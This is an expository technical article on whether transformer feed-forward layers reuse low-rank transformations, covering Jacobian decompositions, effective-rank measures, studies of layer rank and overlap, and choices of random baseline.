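# Low-rank and reused computation in transformer feed-forward layers

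## Feed-forward layers and what it means to reuse a transformation

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of similar blocks before it predicts the next token. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward layer, which applies the same weights to each position separately. Many papers call the feed-forward layer the MLP, short for multilayer perceptron.

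Feed-forward layers hold most of a typical transformer's weights. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) puts their share at two-thirds, with $8d^2$ parameters per block against $4d^2$ for attention, where $d$ is the length of the token vectors. Researchers disagree about what these weights do. A feed-forward layer may work like a large table with separate entries for separate inputs, or it may repeatedly apply a modest number of transformations to inputs that otherwise have little in common. To tell these apart, we first need to define a transformation and what it means to use one twice, which takes a little linear algebra.

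The vector at each position is called the residual stream because layers add to it and never replace it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" by adding a vector back. One feed-forward layer typically has four times as many hidden units, or neurons, as the stream has dimensions, so at the midpoint of a fifty-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

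### The formula

In its plain form a feed-forward layer computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b).$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream vector at one position, $W_{\text{in}}$ is a matrix with one row per neuron, $b$ is a list of constants (the biases), and $W_{\text{out}}$ is a matrix with one column per neuron. The function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron's number separately. The simplest choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without $\sigma$, the two matrices could be multiplied into one, and the layer would multiply every input by that same matrix and add the same constant vector.

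Writing $w_{\text{in},i}$ for row $i$ of the first matrix and $w_{\text{out},i}$ for column $i$ of the second turns the same formula into a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(w_{\text{in},i}\cdot x + b_i)\; w_{\text{out},i}.$$

Each neuron takes the dot product of the input with its reading vector, applies $\sigma$, and adds its writing vector, scaled by the result, to the residual stream. The model that Geva and colleagues studied has $d = 1024$ and 4,096 neurons per layer, so each of its 16 feed-forward layers has about 8.4 million weights.

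Recent models mostly use a gated variant, which Noam Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020):

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\big[\,\phi(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\text{in}}\,x)\,\big],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry and $\phi$ is usually SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. This version, SwiGLU, runs in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). Each neuron now has two reading vectors. One measures the input, and the other sets how much of the measurement gets through.

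### The Jacobian as a sum of rank-one pieces

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. A rank-one matrix has the form $uv^\top$. It takes the dot product of the input with $v$ and multiplies $u$ by the result. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and the singular value decomposition (SVD) gives one such sum, $M = \sum_k s_k u_k v_k^\top$, in which the $u_k$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, as are the $v_k$, and the singular values $s_k$ run from largest to smallest. Keeping only the first $r$ terms gives the closest matrix of rank $r$. Rank counts every nonzero singular value equally, however small. A matrix with singular values 3 and 0.01 has rank two but behaves almost exactly like a matrix of rank one, so people who measure rank prefer effective ranks, which give small singular values less weight.

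A feed-forward layer is not a matrix, but near any given input it behaves like one. That matrix is the Jacobian, $J(x)$, whose entry in row $j$ and column $k$ gives the rate at which output coordinate $j$ changes as input coordinate $k$ changes. It follows from the sum over neurons. Let $a_i = w_{\text{in},i}\cdot x + b_i$ be the number that reaches neuron $i$. A nudge to $x_k$ changes $a_i$ at the rate $(w_{\text{in},i})_k$, and so changes $\sigma(a_i)$ at the rate $\sigma'(a_i)\,(w_{\text{in},i})_k$. That change reaches output coordinate $j$ with weight $(w_{\text{out},i})_j$. Adding up the neurons gives

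$$J(x) = \sum_i \sigma'(a_i)\; w_{\text{out},i}\,w_{\text{in},i}^\top = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma'(a)\big)\,W_{\text{in}}.$$

Each neuron contributes one rank-one matrix to the layer's Jacobian, and the input affects only the matrix's coefficient. With ReLU, the coefficient is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, so the Jacobian is the sum of the matrices for the neurons that are on.

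Every feed-forward layer uses one fixed set of rank-one pieces for all its inputs, even if its weights are random, so the existence of a shared set is not evidence that the layer has learned to reuse computation. A low-dimensional set of Jacobians isn't evidence either. For a layer with $d = 1024$, the Jacobians live in a space of about a million dimensions, and 4,096 neurons confine them to a subspace with at most 0.4% of those dimensions, even before training. The claim worth testing is that far fewer pieces than there are neurons, possibly pieces of higher rank, can reproduce what the layer does on the inputs it receives in practice.

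The gated variant complicates the bookkeeping slightly. Write $g_i$ for neuron $i$'s row of $W_{\text{gate}}$. The product rule gives

$$J(x) = \sum_i w_{\text{out},i}\,\big[\phi(g_i\cdot x)\,w_{\text{in},i} + \phi'(g_i\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in},i}\cdot x)\,g_i\big]^\top.$$

Each neuron still adds one rank-one matrix at each input, but its reading direction now varies with the input, within the plane spanned by its two reading vectors. The fixed set of rank-one matrices therefore has two per neuron. One can also treat the gate values as constants for a given input instead of differentiating them. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) uses this to show that the gated hidden layer is exactly a mixture of linear maps of rank at most one, weighted by the gate values.

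### Four claims that sound alike

Discussions of "low-rank" or "shared" computation in these layers tend to run together four claims.

- The weights have low rank. This concerns $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ alone, and a researcher can check it without running the model on any text.
- The Jacobian at one input has low rank. Near that input, the layer responds to only a few directions of change. *Equivalent linear mappings of large language models* goes further in the same local spirit and writes a whole model's output as a linear map, computed afresh for each input.
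- Different inputs share the same transformations. A small set of linear maps does causal work across many inputs that differ in content or task.
- Different layers share the same transformations. The comparison makes sense because all layers read from and add to the same stream. The neurons inside a layer have no natural order, however, so *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) first permutes them into alignment and only then averages the weights of several layers.

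Low-rank weights give a feed-forward layer a low-rank Jacobian, since a product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors. The Jacobian can also be low-rank because few neurons are active, even when the weights are not low-rank. Geva and colleagues found that between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons were active on a typical input. At 10%, only about 410 neurons are active, which limits the Jacobian's rank to about 410 out of a possible 1,024, whatever the weights are. At 50%, 2,048 neurons are active, so sparsity does not limit the rank.

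Low rank, in turn, implies nothing about sharing, as a layer small enough to work out by hand shows. Take $d = 2$ and four ReLU neurons, each with bias $-1$, with reading vectors $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Each neuron switches on when the input lies more than one unit out along its own half-axis. Let the writing vectors be $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. At each of the inputs $(2,0)$, $(-2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$ exactly one neuron fires, and the four Jacobians, in that order, are

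$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer's Jacobians at these four inputs each have rank one, but they are linearly independent, so no set of three matrices can produce them all by weighted sums. The layer therefore has a different local linear transformation at each input.

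Now keep everything except the writing vectors, and make those $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The two inputs on the horizontal axis now have the same Jacobian, and so do the two on the vertical axis:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\ \text{(horizontal)},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\ \text{(vertical)}.$$

Four neurons implement two transformations, and the layer has a one-line description: it pulls each coordinate one unit towards zero and stops there. All the ranks are as they were, two for each weight matrix and one for each Jacobian, so a researcher who measured only ranks could not tell the two layers apart. (At $(2,2)$ two neurons fire in either layer and the Jacobian has rank two, so low rank depends on the input as well as on the layer.)

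A layer can also reuse a transformation that is not low-rank. If all its neurons stayed on, it would apply the same full-rank matrix to every input.

### When neurons are the wrong pieces

Neurons are the obvious units for dividing up a feed-forward layer, but many researchers doubt that they are the right ones. They suspect superposition, in which the network stores more features or computations than it has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. A thousand-dimensional space has only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions but room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, and a network can tolerate the small interference if its features are rarely active together. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) states the idea as a claim about computation, that a dense model approximates a much larger, untangled sparse network. Under superposition, one neuron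 takes part in many unrelated computations. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe the converse problem, that one interpretable feature is a combination of extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity to account for.

Researchers use two tools to try to undo the overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector $y$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It computes $s = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,y + b_{\text{enc}})$ and reconstructs $\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b_{\text{dec}}$. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most entries of $s$ at zero. An SAE describes what a vector contains but not how the layer computed it. A transcoder has nearly the same form, but it predicts the feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input, so it is a wider, sparsely active substitute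 for the layer. Oldfield and colleagues trained transcoders with 24,576 units for the smallest version of GPT-2, whose feed-forward layers have 3,072 neurons.

The Jacobian formula also applies to a transcoder. Only active units contribute pieces, so the Jacobian's rank at a given position is at most the number of units active there, which averages to the transcoder's L0. With exactly thirty units active, the rank is at most thirty, whatever the rank of the layer the transcoder imitates. A low-rank transcoder Jacobian therefore reflects the sparsity chosen in training and does not show that the original layer's computation is low-rank at each input.

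A Jacobian also describes only small changes, so it may not predict what a layer does when its input changes more. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained one SAE on the input of a feed-forward layer and another on its output, with a penalty that pushes each output feature to depend on few input features. In layer 15 of Pythia-410m, a small open model, they lowered an active input feature by 1, where the median activation is 2.5. For 97.7% of feature pairs, the resulting change in the output feature was close to the size the Jacobian predicted. Some of this linearity comes from the training penalty, since ordinary SAEs gave a noticeably lower proportion of linear relations. The result still suggests that the Jacobian stays accurate well beyond infinitesimal changes when only one feature changes at a time.

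### Rival pictures of the layer

The oldest current account of feed-forward layers treats them as key-value memories. Geva and colleagues describe each reading vector as a key that detects a pattern in the text so far and each writing vector as the value stored under it. The layer returns a weighted sum of the values. This is the formula of an earlier design called a neural memory, without the softmax that makes the weights add up to one. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys and collected the 25 training prefixes that activated each most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. The values fit this account less well. The researchers checked how often the token a value ranked highest matched the next token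 of its key's top example. The match rate was close to zero in the lower layers and rose to 3.5% in layers 11 to 16, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

The same experiments give two reasons not to take the table too literally. With 10% to 50% of neurons active on a typical input, the average neuron is active at a tenth or more of all positions, which is at least ten million in a corpus of 100 million tokens. The 25 prefixes examined for a neuron are only the strongest of these activations. Also, in at least 68% of cases the layer's top predicted token differed from the top token of every entry in it, so in those cases the output was a blend of entries. The layer's prediction matched that of a single entry mostly when the continuation was very common or the input was very short.

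Later work has kept the key-value picture but loosened it. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey, reports a hypothesis that imprecise matching lets several unrelated facts share one key space. *STEM* (2026) describes the gated variant in the same terms, with the gate as a second set of keys. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), attention heads pass information about a sequence to the feed-forward layers, which hold the memories. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, defend using neurons as units of analysis. They trained simple classifiers on a few features at a time in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The layer's own neurons reached an accuracy of 0.827, against 0.846 for a sparse autoencoder and 0.854 for a transcoder. A model with random weights scored 0.798, so the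 test barely separates learned structure from none. Their more informative finding is that most transcoder features had no similar counterpart among the layer's own neurons. This could mean that transcoders recover features hidden by superposition, or that they create features that the model doesn't have.

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic object that transcoders "shatter" a computation into tiny pieces. When they traced how a model adds numbers, the transcoder features looked like rows of a table, one of them standing for "6 + 9 = 5 (mod 10)". They grant that the table is accurate in a sense, but think it misses structure. Suppose a model places the ten digits evenly around a circle. Adding 6 is then a rotation by 216 degrees, which one small matrix can perform for every digit, whereas a table needs ten entries. Their proposed unit is a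 linear map that the layer applies to the whole residual stream vector when some condition on the input holds. They argue that a layer reuses a manageable number of these maps to do most of its computation.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split each feed-forward weight matrix into rank-one components and order these by how sharply the model's error depends on them, averaged over a large sample of text. They interpret the top components as carrying structure that many inputs share, and the bottom ones as serving narrow purposes, such as reciting a memorised passage. Removing the bottom components damaged arithmetic and recall of facts, while logical reasoning and the ability to answer from a supplied text remained mostly intact.

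Whether a transformation counts as reused depends on the range of inputs considered. A rotation that adds 6 to any digit is widely reused within arithmetic but rarely used in ordinary text, so the same matrix could be described as both shared and narrow. These accounts may therefore conflict less than they seem to over arithmetic, which is the leading example of shared operators in one and relies on narrow components in the other.

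## Measuring the rank of a feed-forward layer

Measuring a layer's rank takes little compute and narrows the possible answers to whether the layer reuses its transformations, but it cannot settle the question. A researcher can measure the rank of the weight matrices, of the layer's outputs over a body of text, or of the local linear map at each input. The same layer can look low-rank by one of these measurements and nearly full-rank by another. The result depends almost as much on the formula for effective rank as on which of these is measured.

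### Effective rank

Researchers use several formulas for effective rank. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026), a study of attention activations, uses the stable rank, which divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest square. The participation ratio is a close relative that depends less on the single largest value:

$$\mathrm{srank}(M)=\frac{\sum_k s_k^2}{s_1^2},\qquad \mathrm{PR}(M)=\frac{\big(\sum_k s_k^2\big)^2}{\sum_k s_k^4}.$$

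If a matrix has $n$ equal nonzero singular values and the rest are zero, both formulas give $n$. Otherwise the participation ratio lies between the stable rank and the exact rank.

For a matrix with singular values 4, 2, 2 and 1, the stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, which is 25/16, or 1.56. The participation ratio is the square of that sum divided by the sum of the fourth powers, which is 625/289, or 2.16. Some researchers instead divide the singular values by their sum (here 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9) and take the exponential of the entropy of these shares, which gives 3.57. Others count the singular values above some small fraction of the largest, such as 1%, which gives 4.

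In a large matrix, the stable rank can be much smaller than the number of singular values above a threshold. A matrix with one singular value of 1 and a thousand of 0.02 has a stable rank of 1.4, although 1,001 of its singular values exceed 1% of the largest. A stable rank close to one means that one direction dominates, but it doesn't determine how many weak directions there are.

### The weight matrices

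To measure the rank of the weights, one takes the SVD of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ separately, and of $W_{\text{gate}}$ in a gated layer, because their product would describe a layer whose neurons are all on. According to *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* (2026), feed-forward weight matrices are numerically full-rank but have a lower effective rank. The paper also notes that products of random matrices tend to have low effective rank before any training, so a low effective rank means little without a random baseline.

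In 2022, researchers tried to interpret these singular vectors in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. Singular vectors on the residual stream side have the same length as a token vector, so the researchers multiplied them by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into a prediction and looked at the highest-scoring tokens. Many of the resulting lists had an obvious theme, such as politics. They labelled 960 directions of $W_{\text{in}}$ by hand, 40 per layer, and found that the share with a recognisable theme rose with depth. Random Gaussian matrices gave lists with no theme. When they deleted a direction whose list was about fire from one attention matrix, the model became less likely to complete a fitting prompt with "fire". Deleting one direction in one layer rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, which they attributed to many layers doing similar work.

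Critics raised objections that apply to any study of singular vectors. The SVD returns perpendicular vectors, and no more of them than the matrix has dimensions, whereas superposed features overlap and may far outnumber the dimensions. For example, if three features are unit vectors $f_1, f_2, f_3$ in a plane, 120 degrees apart, then a matrix that reads and writes along each of them, $\sum_i f_i f_i^\top$, equals 1.5 times the identity. Both singular values are 1.5, so the SVD can return any perpendicular pair of unit vectors, and no such pair contains more than one of the three features. The 2022 researchers replied that the SVD might still find a useful average of features that the network packs close together.

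Features may also be rays, where only one side of a direction carries the meaning. A ReLU neuron with no bias responds to inputs on the positive side of its reading vector and outputs zero for the rest. The SVD cannot distinguish the two sides, because flipping the signs of both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves $s_k u_k v_k^\top$ unchanged. Finally, when two singular values are nearly equal, a little noise in the matrix mixes their singular vectors, and only the plane they span is well defined.

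Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tested which singular directions GPT-2 Small needs for a task. They decomposed the matrices of its attention heads and feed-forward layers, with the biases included as an extra row, and gave each singular direction an adjustable number $m$ between 0 and 1. Each direction received $m$ times its usual input plus $1-m$ times its input from a run on a slightly altered prompt with a different right answer. They trained the $m$ values towards zero while keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones, as measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

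They did this for three tasks. Indirect object identification means completing "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to" with "Jerry". In the greater-than task, the model must continue with a number larger than one it has seen. In the pronoun task, it must choose the pronoun that fits a name.

| Task | Singular directions dropped | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match with the full model |
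|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not applicable | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the loss on the last two tasks as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with an exact match of 0.33 on greater-than. They also found that the learned directions reproduced the model's behaviour much better than the directions with the largest singular values, and better than random ones. If that holds generally, the singular values of a weight matrix are a poor guide to which of its directions matter for a given task.

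The 91% to 97% figure overstates how little of the model a task uses. A dropped direction still runs on input from a nearly identical prompt, so it can still do any computation the two prompts share. Only the directions that must carry the difference between the prompts need to be kept. The percentages also combine attention and feed-forward layers, and Ahmad and colleagues learned a separate mask for each task on one small model.

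### The outputs over a dataset

The rank of a layer's outputs can be measured by running the model on text, stacking the layer's output vectors into a matrix with one row per token, subtracting the mean row from each row, and taking the SVD. The singular values show how many directions the outputs vary along in practice, which cannot be determined from the weights alone.

Feed-forward outputs use nearly all of their dimensions. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025), 100% of the singular values of feed-forward outputs exceeded 1% of the largest, compared with 74.7% for attention outputs. The rest of the model also needs most of the dimensions of feed-forward outputs. Replacing an output with zeros lowers the model's predictive accuracy, and recovering 99% of that loss took 95.3% of the dimensions for feed-forward outputs and 39.1% for attention outputs.

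This limits how simple a shared set of transformations could be. If a layer had $k$ linear maps, each of rank $r$, and applied some weighted sum of them to each input, then apart from a constant, all its outputs would lie in a subspace of at most $kr$ dimensions. If a layer with $d = 1024$ needs 95.3% of its dimensions, $kr$ must be at least 976, so ten maps would need an average rank of 98 and thirty maps an average rank of 33. A handful of rank-one maps therefore cannot closely approximate the layer, but a few high-rank maps or a thousand rank-one maps could. The bound of 976 may be slightly too high, because a better choice of dimensions might recover the same loss with fewer.

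A feed-forward layer whose outputs have high rank can still lower the effective rank of the residual stream if it adds mostly to directions that are already strong. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured the stream's effective rank after each update in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three question-answering datasets. At the bottleneck layer, the feed-forward update lowered the rank by 6.6% on average (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 12.9%), and the attention update raised it by 5.4%. The feed-forward update lowered the rank and the attention update raised it in all six combinations of model and dataset.

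### One matrix for the whole dataset

One can also fit the single matrix that best maps a layer's recorded inputs to its recorded outputs. Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) did this in *CAST* for whole transformer blocks, including attention. They collected hidden states for 2,000 sequences of Wikipedia text, subtracted the means, and solved for the matrix $T$ that minimises the squared error. Their effective rank is the number of singular values of $T$ above a fraction of the largest.

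The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and twelve blocks. The effective rank of $T$ was 683, 740 and 728 in the first three blocks, fell to 323 in the fourth, and climbed steadily to 756 in the last. Fu and colleagues interpret this as compression followed by expansion. They found a milder form of the pattern in Llama-3.2-1B and in a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In RoBERTa, which uses the text on both sides of a token, the rank was high throughout.

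The paper's table of results can be used to check how far the pattern depends on the formula for rank. Besides the effective rank, it lists the gap between the largest and smallest singular values, divided by the mean. For the second block this is 21.02, so the largest singular value is at least 21 times the mean. Since $\sum_k s_k^2 \le s_1 \sum_k s_k$, the stable rank is at most 768/21.02, or about 37. For the tenth block the gap is 2.74, so the largest singular value is at most 3.74 times the mean. Since $\sum_k s_k^2$ is at least 768 times the squared mean, the stable rank is at least 768/3.74², or about 55. The second block therefore has a lower stable rank than the tenth, although its effective rank, which is a count, is higher (740 against 628). The reported compression and expansion may partly reflect a few very large singular values in the early blocks.

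Fu and colleagues also report how much of the output $T$ fails to explain, with values that run from 8.92 in the second block to 38.40 in the last. A best fit cannot do worse than predicting the mean, so these are presumably percentages. One matrix that leaves only 9% to 38% of a block's output unexplained might look like strong evidence of sharing. It is weaker than it looks, because an average can fit tolerably without matching any of the things it averages. Take the four-neuron layer from the previous section that applies a different rank-one map at each of four inputs. The best single matrix for those inputs is

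$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0\\-0.25&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

written to act on column vectors. It has rank two, resembles none of the four local maps, and leaves 29% of the output unexplained, which is within the range for GPT-2. Four points are easy to fit, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a fit over a dataset clearly cannot replace a look at the individual inputs.

### The local map and the detached Jacobian

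The obvious matrix to measure at a single input is the Jacobian, which is the sum of the neurons' rank-one matrices, each weighted by its coefficient $\sigma'(a_i)$. Its rank can be found with an SVD. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) defines a layer's local rank as the average of this rank over many inputs. In a small network with 200 neurons per layer, the local rank fell suddenly late in training.

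Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, constructed a matrix that gives the output when multiplied by the input, which the ordinary Jacobian generally does not. He calls it the detached Jacobian. The construction relies on the fact that each nonlinear step in many current models has the form $A(x)\,x$, where the matrix $A(x)$ depends on the input $x$. Holding this matrix fixed at its value for one particular input $x^*$ makes the step linear without changing its output at $x^*$.

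For a gated feed-forward layer, the frozen part is the gate:

$$J^+(x^*) = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}\,x^*)\big)\,W_{\text{in}},\qquad \mathrm{FF}(x^*) = J^+(x^*)\,x^*.$$

To extend this to the whole model, Golden also freezes the attention weights and the number that each normalisation layer divides by. He marks the frozen quantities as constants in the software that computes derivatives ("detaching" them), so that an ordinary derivative calculation returns $J^+$. These models have no biases (added constants), so what remains is a chain of linear maps, and the output vector is the sum of the input token vectors, each multiplied by its own matrix, $y^* = \sum_i J_i^+(x^*)\,x_i^*$.

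The detached Jacobian reproduces the output at one point, while the ordinary Jacobian better predicts the output at nearby points. A single number passing through SiLU, which is $x$ times the sigmoid of $x$, shows the difference. At $x = 2$ the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.76. The detached Jacobian holds the sigmoid fixed at 0.881, so multiplying it by 2 gives the output exactly. The ordinary derivative is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18, which is wrong. At $x = 3$ the true output is 2.86. The fixed sigmoid predicts 2.64, while the tangent line from $x = 2$ predicts 2.85.

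*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, the later version of the work, reports a relative error below $10^{-13}$ in double precision for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The first version included a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and Golden also tried Phi 4, Ministral, OLMo 2 and a distilled DeepSeek-R1. The matrices had extremely low effective rank. Over 100 short phrases, the stable rank for the first input token averaged 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. The singular vectors often had a readable meaning. For example, Llama 3.2 3B continues "The bridge out of Marin is the" with "most". The leading output directions for this phrase corresponded to words like "most" and "first", and the leading input directions to "bridge" and "Marin".

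The tiny error confirms the algebra but is not evidence about the model's structure, because for any nonzero input $x$ and output $y$, the rank-one matrix $y x^\top / \lVert x\rVert^2$ also reproduces the output exactly. The frozen matrix also depends on which terms are frozen. SiLU is its input times a sigmoid, so one could freeze the measurement $W_{\text{in}}x$ and the sigmoid and leave $W_{\text{gate}}x$ free. That gives another exact matrix, which reads along different directions and may have a different rank. Golden's matrix deserves attention because it follows one natural path through the model's own weights, but its rank depends partly on that choice of path.

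The rank of a whole model is also a poor guide to the rank of its parts. Golden took the map from the input embeddings up to each layer of Llama 3.2 3B and found that its stable rank fell steadily with depth. It also fell at the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers, apart from a slight rise at layer 3. Some decline is expected when maps are chained. *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* notes that multiplying random Gaussian matrices by one more never raises the effective rank and usually lowers it, though the comparison is loose because a transformer adds each layer's output to the residual stream. When Golden treated each layer as a separate map from its own input to its own output, the stable rank rose to a large peak near the end of the model. A whole model can therefore have a stable rank near one even if its layers each use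 many directions. Golden reports the feed-forward layers only as curves for this one model, which is weak evidence about feed-forward layers in general.

### From rank to overlap

A layer can have low rank at every input and still use a different map for each one. In both four-neuron layers from the previous section, each of the four inputs has a rank-one map, but only one layer reuses its maps. Golden's findings suggest that the maps differ, at least for whole models. The matrices are different for every input sequence and change drastically a short distance from the input. In a pilot experiment, he took the matrix computed at an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into Qwen 3 8B's processing of "Here is a painting of the". The model went on to describe the Golden Gate Bridge. The matrix had carried over content from its original phrase, whereas a general-purpose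 operation would have done something appropriate to paintings. The maps of single layers probably change less abruptly, given how well the Jacobian held up in the test by Farnik and colleagues.

Finding out whether inputs share a transformation requires comparing their local maps. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) provides a method for whole blocks. It takes the leading singular vectors $U'$ and $V'$ of one Jacobian and computes $U'^\top J V'$ for another Jacobian $J$. If the two share singular vectors, the result is nearly diagonal, with the singular values of $J$ along the diagonal. The paper applies this across layers and across token positions. For a feed-forward layer, the comparison should use the layer's output without the residual connection, because the residual connection adds the identity matrix to every map and makes them all look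 alike.

A simpler overlap score treats each local map as a long list of numbers and takes the cosine between two lists:

$$\mathrm{overlap}(x,x')=\frac{\langle J(x),J(x')\rangle}{\lVert J(x)\rVert\,\lVert J(x')\rVert},\qquad \langle A,B\rangle=\sum_{j,k}A_{jk}B_{jk}.$$

A score of 1 means the two maps are the same up to scale. The score has to compare the directions the maps write in as well as the directions they read along. In the four-neuron layer with four unrelated maps, the maps at $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$ both read along the horizontal axis but write in perpendicular directions, so their overlap is 0. In the layer that reuses its maps, the overlap for the same two inputs is 1.

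The calculation is cheaper than it looks, because all the Jacobians are sums over the same rank-one pieces. Write $c(x)$ for the list of neuron coefficients at input $x$. Then

$$\langle J(x),J(x')\rangle = c(x)^\top K\,c(x'),\qquad K_{ij}=(w_{\text{out},i}\cdot w_{\text{out},j})(w_{\text{in},i}\cdot w_{\text{in},j}).$$

The matrix $K$ depends only on the weights, so a researcher can compute it once and then needs only the neuron coefficients for each input. The formula also works for the detached Jacobian of a gated layer, with the gate values as coefficients.

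The products for all pairs of $N$ inputs form an $N \times N$ table whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of all the local maps stacked together. Its effective rank estimates how many distinct maps the layer uses on those inputs. For the two four-neuron layers, the participation ratio of the stack is 3.6 for the layer with unrelated maps and 2.0 for the one that reuses them. In a real layer, a few neurons that are active for nearly every input would raise all the overlaps. Repeating the calculation after subtracting the average map helps distinguish one transformation applied everywhere from a set of transformations that different groups of inputs share.

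## Choosing a random baseline

An effective rank or overlap score is hard to interpret without knowing its value for an untrained layer. In a ReLU layer with 768 input dimensions, 3,072 neurons, Gaussian random weights and no biases, about half the neurons fire at any input. If two inputs are perpendicular, about half the neurons that fire at one also fire at the other. Different neurons' rank-one contributions to the Jacobian are almost perpendicular, so the overlap between the Jacobians at the two inputs is close to the share of firing neurons that the inputs have in common, which is 0.5. For inputs at an angle of $\theta$ radians, the overlap is about $1-\theta/\pi$.

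For 100 mutually perpendicular inputs, the participation ratio of the stacked Jacobians is 3.9. Taken as a count of transformations, this would mean that this random layer reuses about four transformations for all inputs. Subtracting the average map raises the ratio above 90, and the apparent reuse disappears.

### The baselines in use

A baseline can only rule out explanations based on the properties it keeps. If a result also appears in a layer with random weights of the same size, the size of the weights is enough to produce it without any learned pattern.

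| Baseline | What it keeps | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Re-initialised weights, as at the start of training | Architecture, initial weight scale, input text | The architecture or the text produces the result |
| Gaussian weights with each trained matrix's mean and variance (matched norm) | The above, with the trained size of each matrix | Training only changed the size of the weights |
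| Shuffled entries within each matrix | Every individual weight value | A few very large weights produce the result |
| Random matrix with the trained singular values (matched spectrum) | Every effective rank of that matrix | The spectrum produces the result, whatever the directions |
| One re-initialised layer inside a trained model | The real inputs to that layer | The inputs produce the result |
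| Random directions | Number and length of the directions | Any set of directions would do as well |
| Random subspaces | Their dimension and that of the space | Two subspaces overlap by chance |

Multiplying a weight matrix by random rotations gives a baseline with the same singular values, so this baseline cannot test whether a single matrix has low rank. It is more useful for testing overlap. Rotating $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ separately, and only on their residual stream sides, preserves the angles among reading vectors and among writing vectors, and therefore preserves the matrix $K$ from the previous section. Any change in the overlap scores must then come from which neurons fire on real text.

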